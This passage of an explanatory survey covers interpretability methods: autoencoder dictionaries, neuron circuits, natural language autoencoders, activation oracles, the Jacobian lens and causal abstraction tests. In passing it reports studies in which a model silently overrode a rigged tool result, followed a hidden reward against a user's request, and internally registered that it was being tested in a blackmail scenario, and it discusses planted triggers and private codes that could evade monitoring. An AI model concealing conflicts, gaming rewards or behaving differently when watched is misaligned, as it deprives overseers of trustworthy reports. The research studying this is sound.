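The contents of a dictionary also depend on chance and on the dictionary's size. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random numbers they started from. Dictionaries with 131,000 entries, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features between runs. Autoencoders that keep the strongest entries varied more than those trained with the penalty. Also in 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues found that some entries in a larger dictionary carried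 information that a smaller one had missed. Others could be split up, as when an entry for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So a larger dictionary doesn't simply add detail to a smaller one, and neither gives a final list of the model's concepts.

This is awkward for maintenance because a fault report that names entry 4,112 is useless to a colleague with a different dictionary. Teams could agree on one dictionary and store it with the model, as they do with other tools, but its boundaries would still depend partly on chance.

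Reading entries one at a time can miss meaning too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked at words on which two autoencoder units are both active. One unit responded to forms of "add" and its translations, the other to verbs for arranging and sorting. Both were active on verbs such as "insert", "attach", "remove" and "delete", a group that neither unit's label suggests. A language model judged that 7 of 37 such pairs marked a clean concept although the two units had nothing in common. Of 120 pairs examined, 6 had no describable pattern, even though paired units were active together up to 18 times as often as chance would predict.

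A more basic doubt is whether a direction has the same meaning at every strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that pushed a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered for one task but whose sum steered for an unrelated third. Someone might object that these vectors were trained to behave this way and that a model would never use them naturally. Hewitt replies that autoencoder directions have no better claim to being natural, and asks critics to define the word. The experiment shows that such directions exist in common language models, but not how often the model's own features behave this way. It is still a good reason to test a feature at several strengths before relying on its label.

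### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders divide up activations, which are the results of a calculation. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights that perform it. In a common form, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each component $c$ detects one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. The components are trained so that they add up to the original weights, but the model needs only a few of them on any given input, and removing the rest barely changes the answer. This is attractive for maintainers because each component is part of the model's weights, which they could edit directly. The method is newer than autoencoders, and researchers have tried it on far fewer models.

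Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that one such method, VPD, found fewer active components in a model's MLPs than there were neurons. If the neurons stored many extra mechanisms in superposition, we would expect more components than neurons. Linsefors thinks the residual stream does use something like superposition, because it has a greater need for compression, but that in the neurons this would create too much interference and probably wouldn't be worth the error correction it required. This is an informed guess, based partly on toy models. If it's right, the mixing that led researchers to move away from neurons needs another explanation.

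### Neuron circuits

Learned dictionaries became common because neurons looked unreadable. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists the advantages of reading neurons directly that researchers gave up. Reading neurons requires no second model. It identifies parts of the model itself, which anyone can remove to see what they do. Other researchers can also repeat the reading on a later version of the model and compare the results.

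Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits made of neurons really need to be larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Their main task was grammatical agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has", and the score $m$ measures by how much it does. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the score, kept the top ones as the circuit $C$, and replaced every other unit with its average activation. They then computed

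$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the units replaced. If the whole model prefers "have" by 5 points, the emptied model by 0 and the circuit by 4.5, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, replacing the circuit and leaving the rest, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

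Many earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by measuring the MLP's output after its last matrix had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves, before that step, gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. When Arora and colleagues then switched to a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features closed. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

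They also repeated the Dallas question on a version of Llama trained for chat. Automatic tracing returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

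Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons out of 257 partly because they were readable, and they admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections are even harder to interpret. The grammar task required roughly 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, although grammatical agreement in short template sentences is one of the simplest language tasks. Still, if plain neurons give circuits that are just as small, users of autoencoders have to justify a dictionary in some other way, such as by showing that it provides better labels or is useful in practice.

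### One main job

A small circuit is not much help if its parts have no clear meaning. Cammarata, who worked on some of the research that established polysemanticity, now thinks the field misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main function, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

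The word "pole" reflects a change in design. Neurons in most recent models multiply two sums:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs. The first factor acts as a gate. When it is large, the second can make the neuron's activation $h$ strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs often mean different things. Counting the signs separately is reasonable, but it makes 90% easier to reach than it would be for whole neurons.

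In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The jump from 1.7% to 90% combines the effects of different models, better tools and different rules for judging interpretability. Poor tools caused some of the earlier failures. For example, one neuron seemed to respond both to the *Titanic* and to unrelated passages. In those passages it was often predicting the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

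Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends what it detects. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the mixture arbitrary. It would be arbitrary under superposition, where a network packs unrelated things together because they don't interfere, and we can infer almost nothing about why things share a neuron from what they are.

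The two explanations make different predictions about small networks, which Cammarata tested on versions of InceptionV1, the image classifier that provided much of the early evidence. Improving the architecture while keeping the size and training data the same made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. Cammarata also re-examined the circuit that had introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, a car feature had seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons for later layers to recover, but Cammarata found that no later neuron recovers it.

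This is strong evidence about one family of image classifiers. The language model figures are an estimate from an essay presented as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on the number.

### Testing the descriptions

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for every token raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9%.

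Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things each neuron does. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, rather than comparing only the texts that activate it, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The others had a few, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

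AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- The team replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
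- From the descriptions, models wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Writing new text is the most impressive of these tests, because a label that only fitted old examples would probably fail it. The 95% figure is less informative, since random text is an easy comparison for a neuron that is rarely active. A maintainer would more often need to know whether a Colorado neuron also responds to Utah.

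Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied the outputs of neurons. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so its output may have a clear meaning even when its inputs vary. They read these outputs with the J-lens, a tool that shows which concepts are present partway through a model's layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

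One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is simple. An automatic description based on when the neuron is active does not mention John, so a maintainer searching for that name would not have found it.

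Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A companion piece tests whether neurons can be used to detect harmful text and compares neurons before and after fine-tuning.

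The 1% figure concerns what a neuron contributes on a given occasion, not how many parts of the model's behaviour depend on it. The "John" neuron is readable, but different tasks share it, as they share Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a 6 to a 9. A maintainer who switched off the neuron to fix an answer about password cracking might damage answers about the Bible.

### How much counts, and on which texts

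All of these percentages depend on where researchers draw the line between strong and weak activations. Cammarata acknowledges this and argues that weak activations mostly add related material, which for the *Titanic* neuron is other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Tigges and colleagues find that the model depends more on stronger activations and that descriptions predict them better. Their descriptions are therefore best in the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range.

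Whether the rest can be ignored depends on the purpose. A 2.9% rise in average loss is small, but it could hide large errors on a few tokens. If the loss was 2.0 per token, the rise is 0.058. If it all fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Nothing suggests that the damage is this concentrated, but maintainers often work on rare faults, and an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about those.

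The share of neurons a model needs also doesn't show how many it needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
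|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even the lower share is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that they left untouched a shared expert, a block that processes every token. With that block counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%.

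inneratom-ai also suspects that the router makes expert neurons look tidier than they are, by sending each expert a narrow selection of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons still appeared nearly as selective when k-means, and not the router, did the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

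These numbers don't contradict the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "have" and "has" is one narrow decision, while preserving all of a model's predictions involves everything it does at that moment. A maintainer investigating a specific fault is closer to the narrow case, but one who wants to rule out unpleasant surprises has hundreds of thousands of active neurons to consider for every token.

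What counts as one concept is harder to settle by measurement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, whether or not people understand it. That definition leaves open whether "diy" and "do it yourself" are one concept, and whether the same idiom in two languages is. An imaginative judge can find a link between almost any two things, so a high share of neurons with "one job" may partly reflect generous judging. Cammarata's best answer is that researchers can watch the extensions happen during training, which leaves less room for explanations invented afterwards. A better check would be to show judges real mixtures alongside fake ones that combine the jobs of two random neurons, and see whether they can tell them apart. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

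A high score from an automatic tool doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning either. The neuron in the small Gemma model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose scored 0.93 before *DUNE* split it into 24 narrower units. That model also needed the largest share of its neurons in the Gemma comparison, so small language models may be messier than the models Cammarata and Tigges studied.

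testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different objection: people want interpretability mainly for behaviour they did not expect, while the published results may come mostly from familiar kinds of text. The post suggests trying the methods on patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause strange behaviour, on system prompts, and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This seems right, and fairly cheap to do. A description that holds up on encyclopaedia articles and fails on malicious prompts would fail where a maintainer needs it most.

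### Readable parts and a readable whole

Even if every unit had a short, accurate label, understanding the model would still require knowing how the units affect one another. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The researchers replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then calculated the direct effect of every word piece, position and feature on every other unit it could influence. There are about 331 million of these effects, which they call virtual weights, because units that used to share the residual stream's 256 numbers now have their own explicit connections.

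Many of these connections are accidents. In the three-feature example, reading "code" gave −0.5 whenever the text was French, although nobody intended a link. In the tiny model too, the largest direct connection from the word piece "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. A maintainer who read the connections in order of size would start with one that only makes the model's predictions worse.

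The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", using three paths: directly from the current word piece, through attention, and through the MLP. The paths give their highest scores to " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", which are all wrong. The model outputs "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly. A reader who was told only each path's top choice would have an accurate description of each path but would still predict the wrong answer.

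To separate real connections from accidental ones, the researchers estimated how much each virtual weight changes the model's predictions, and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss. A weight's size was a poor guide to whether it helped, since helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, the usual unit for prediction error, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Although the parts had become easier to read, the helpful weights that remained still outnumbered the weights of the original model.

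The researchers suspect that better units would shorten the list, and a maintainer with one fault to fix doesn't need all of it. But the result comes from a model thousands of times smaller than those in commercial use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change in priorities at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives priority to safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months, and to describing what goes on in a model at other levels of abstraction.

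## Can a model's internal state be put into plain language?

Even with a label for every unit, a maintainer still has to combine thousands of labels to work out what a model is doing. A few sentences describing the model's state at a given moment would be much easier to use. Asking the model for this description is unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had carried a 1 when adding two numbers, but it had not. Researchers have therefore built tools that translate activations into words.

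### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only that description and outputs an estimate of the activation. If the estimate is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in the activation.

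Untrained copies write nonsense when they receive an activation as if it were a word, so training begins with a warm-up. The researchers record the activation at the end of many text snippets and have Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After that, nobody supplies descriptions. The verbalizer writes its own, and training adjusts both models to reduce the average rebuilding error:

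$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$ from $z$. The reconstructor learns directly from the error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the kind of description that led to a small error.

To report progress, the researchers compare this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

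$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the trained pair reduces it to 0.15, the pair explains 0.7 of the variance. The fraction of variance explained was 0.3–0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm-up, the descriptions became garbled even as the score rose. The warm-up and a penalty for drifting too far from it prevent this. But the warm-up also makes the descriptions start out as imitations of Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about how a language model reads.

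A good reconstruction score does not guarantee that the descriptions are true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "French" whenever an activation represented Spanish, and "Spanish" whenever it represented French. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the score would be unchanged, but readers would be misled. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such private conventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely hurt the score, but a consistent swap could survive that test. Denamganaï also gave descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, and found signs of a private convention in one of two tools for open models.

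### Answers in Russian

The clearest maintenance case concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, it represented the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, according to plain-language descriptions of its internal state. The user had mentioned vodka, but that probably didn't cause the reply in Russian, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

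Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. Mentions of the eventual answer's language appeared well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This suggested that the model had learned to guess users' native languages from faint cues. The researchers suspected that the cause was faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such data when they looked for it.

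This is useful maintenance, and like OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins, it led to the training data rather than to a component of the model. Finding the faulty examples supports the explanation, but the decisive test would be to retrain without them and see whether the switching stops. We can't tell from this case how much work the descriptions saved, because English prompts with foreign-language answers are a fairly obvious thing to search for.

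In another case, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. They had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend working in this order, using descriptions to form a hypothesis and then a slower method to check it.

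### Editing the description

A description of a model's internal state could be accurate about information that the model never uses. Researchers tested for this by editing a description and checking whether the model's behaviour changed to match.

They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the two results, and steered the model with it at the line break:

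$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on this model.

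The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have made that word more likely without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt promised a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers more common, although the edit named no particular number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

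### Invented details

Many descriptions contain false claims, an error researchers call confabulation. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that states a performer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description listed three other names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

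Lek and colleagues had a language model check the claims made by four tools that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. However, a second judge, which saw only the description, picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. An unsupported claim may still be right about the model, because the model can represent things that the text doesn't state, but that can't justify giving three different real names.

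Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding an activation only requires identifying it, which a false sentence can do. An invented name may still signal to the reconstructor that the text was giving someone's real name. More training may not reduce false claims. In Anthropic's tests on its own models, their rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained the tools on three open models, confabulation increased as rebuilding improved. They slowed the increase by training the reconstructor to estimate the range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess.

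Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest some rules of thumb for reading past the inventions:

- Trust the theme more than names, numbers and quotations.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.
- Check anything about the input against the input itself.

They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the rebuilding more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

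These rules help a maintainer find the topic, but a diagnosis often depends on a detail. For each of about 90 conversations per model, Denamganaï wrote a short true account and fluent rivals that changed one or two claims, then asked a language model to rank them. A score of 0% is what the judge achieved with shuffled evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 92–100% with the transcript, but with only the descriptions it scored 12% for one open model and about 25% for the other. The descriptions showed which conversation an activation came from but were little help in choosing between similar accounts of it.

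For a maintainer who has the transcript, descriptions are most valuable for what it leaves out, but the result was also poor there. Denamganaï put hints in multiple-choice questions and used runs without the hint to determine when the hint had caused the answer. A probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Both models were small by current standards, and the tools for Anthropic's larger models may do better.

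There is some evidence that plain-language descriptions can reflect a model's internal state. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represents that it is being tested without saying so. In a scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail an engineer, one description of its internal state read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when they steered the model towards representing a test, and generally less often when they made the prompts more realistic. In ten of 16 standard evaluations, the descriptions mentioned testing for more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The frequency of these mentions is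 useful for comparing conditions but doesn't give the probability that the model thinks it is being tested.

### Asking questions of an activation

An older tool, the activation oracle, is a copy of a model fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained these copies on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about instructions in a system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activations.

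An oracle could answer correctly just by recovering the prompt's text from the activations, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also discusses. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people and then gave them a prompt containing only a name. The oracles answered questions about the person, such as their favourite food, correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The answers were not in the prompt, so the oracles must have read some of them from the activations. Nobody had trained the oracles to express doubt, so they answered even when they had little evidence.

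Oracles are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, whereas natural language autoencoders need only activations and the reconstruction error. This difference matters when a maintainer doesn't know what to ask. Few people would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.6 represented an English-speaking user as Russian before reading the autoencoder's descriptions. A question can also influence what an oracle makes up. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

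Oracles need less compute, however. Training one for a model with 70 billion weights took 90 GPU-hours, while the main training stage of an autoencoder for a 27-billion-weight model took about 580. The autoencoder also writes around 500 tokens about each activation, so using it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Words the model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a cheaper method that can't write sentences but also can't invent a story. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. It relies on the average effect of small changes:

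$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The fraction is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. It shows how much a slight change to each number in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ changes each number in the final residual stream at position $t'$. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 texts. If a small change raises the score for "spider" by 0.6 in one text and 0.2 in another, the average is 0.4. Averaging separates the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses the concept in one text.

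A maintainer reads an activation by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this succeeded on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

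Some directions seem to serve many parts of the model. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction could change the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda compares shared directions to the clear interfaces of well-organised code. These directions resemble global variables at least as closely, because many components can read them and nothing lists which ones do.

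Nanda regards the lens as a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. It shows which variables the model holds but not how the model computes them, so a maintainer can see 21 become 42 without learning how the model doubled it. The lens also reads one token at a time, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer phrases. In the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey made the lens more reliable by grouping similar activations at each layer, computing a separate Jacobian for each group, and giving little weight to groups that produced poor readings.

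### What stays out of words

Anthropic's researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of an activation that is a combination of a few of these word directions. About 25 words are active in it at a time, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations. The researchers compare it to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

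The researchers tested which tasks depend on the J-space by changing its contents and leaving the rest of the activation alone. In one experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model answered questions about a Spanish passage. In another, they replaced any line length in the forties with one in the sixties.

| Task | Usual result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
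| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Notice an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |
| State a line's length in characters | 46 | 65 |
| Break lines at the right width | About the right place | Same place |

The model used the language or the line length in all six tasks, but the swap affected only the tasks that required it to report or reason with that information. While the model was only breaking lines, the lens showed no numbers. A maintainer using the lens to investigate a line-breaking fault would find nothing, even though the model was tracking the count along a curve in its activations.

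The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a range of layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage, but it scored well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on summaries, translation and multi-step questions. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

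The J-space matters more than its share of the activation, at most 10%, suggests. The researchers split directions for whole concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The other 90% or more of the activation supports grammar, routine text prediction and other processing that the model can do without being able to report on it.

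Other methods can reveal some of this processing, as the analysis of line counting showed. The boundary also depends partly on the lens, which misses concepts that have no single-token name. A natural language autoencoder might describe more, since it is trained to reconstruct the whole activation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the hidden trigger for a behaviour that someone has planted in it.

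For a maintainer, a concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it. Anthropic's researchers expect that the lens could miss misbehaviour in the same way if training had reinforced that behaviour until it became as automatic as breaking a line.

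## How can a maintainer tell whether an explanation is correct?

Text descriptions of activations can contain invented details, and autoencoders trained on the same model can produce different dictionaries, so a maintainer needs to check an explanation against the network. Programmers can test their understanding of ordinary code by pausing it in a debugger, changing a variable and seeing whether the result changes as they expected. Researchers can test an explanation of a network in much the same way, by changing its activations. The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network.

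### Swapping a running total

Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and a maintainer suspects that it works in two steps:

$$s = a + b, \qquad y = s + c$$

Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that adds $b$ and $c$ first gives the same answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

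To test the steps, the maintainer picks some neurons that might hold the running total $s$ and runs the network on two inputs. For (2, 3, 4), the running total should be 5 and the answer is 9. For (6, 1, 9), they are 7 and 16. The maintainer then runs the first input again and patches in the chosen neurons' activations from the second, which researchers call an interchange intervention. The new answer depends on what the neurons hold:

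| What the neurons hold | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| $b + c$ | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| Only $a$ | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |

A single swap could produce 11 by chance, so researchers try many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement as:

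$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. So changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as making the matching change to the algorithm and running it.

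The running total may not be stored in any single neuron. One neuron might hold $s + 2c$ and another $s - 2c$, so that only their average equals $s$. With $s = 5$ and $c = 4$, they hold 13 and −3. To raise the running total to 7 without changing $c$, the maintainer has to set them to 15 and −1. Geiger and colleagues describe something similar in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that held those intermediate results, but they found the results after rotating the coordinates of a layer. The test therefore needs a mapping from activations to variables as well as an algorithm, and someone has to decide which mappings to allow.

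### Many explanations can pass

The swap test can rule out wrong explanations, such as the one that adds $b$ and $c$ first, but it may leave more than one explanation. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks so small that they could try every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, including "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

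Tests on the inside of a network did not show which method it used, although the researchers had hoped they would. Many different circuits reproduced the function without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When the researchers started from algorithms instead, several passed the swap test perfectly, and even one algorithm could be matched to several parts of the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.

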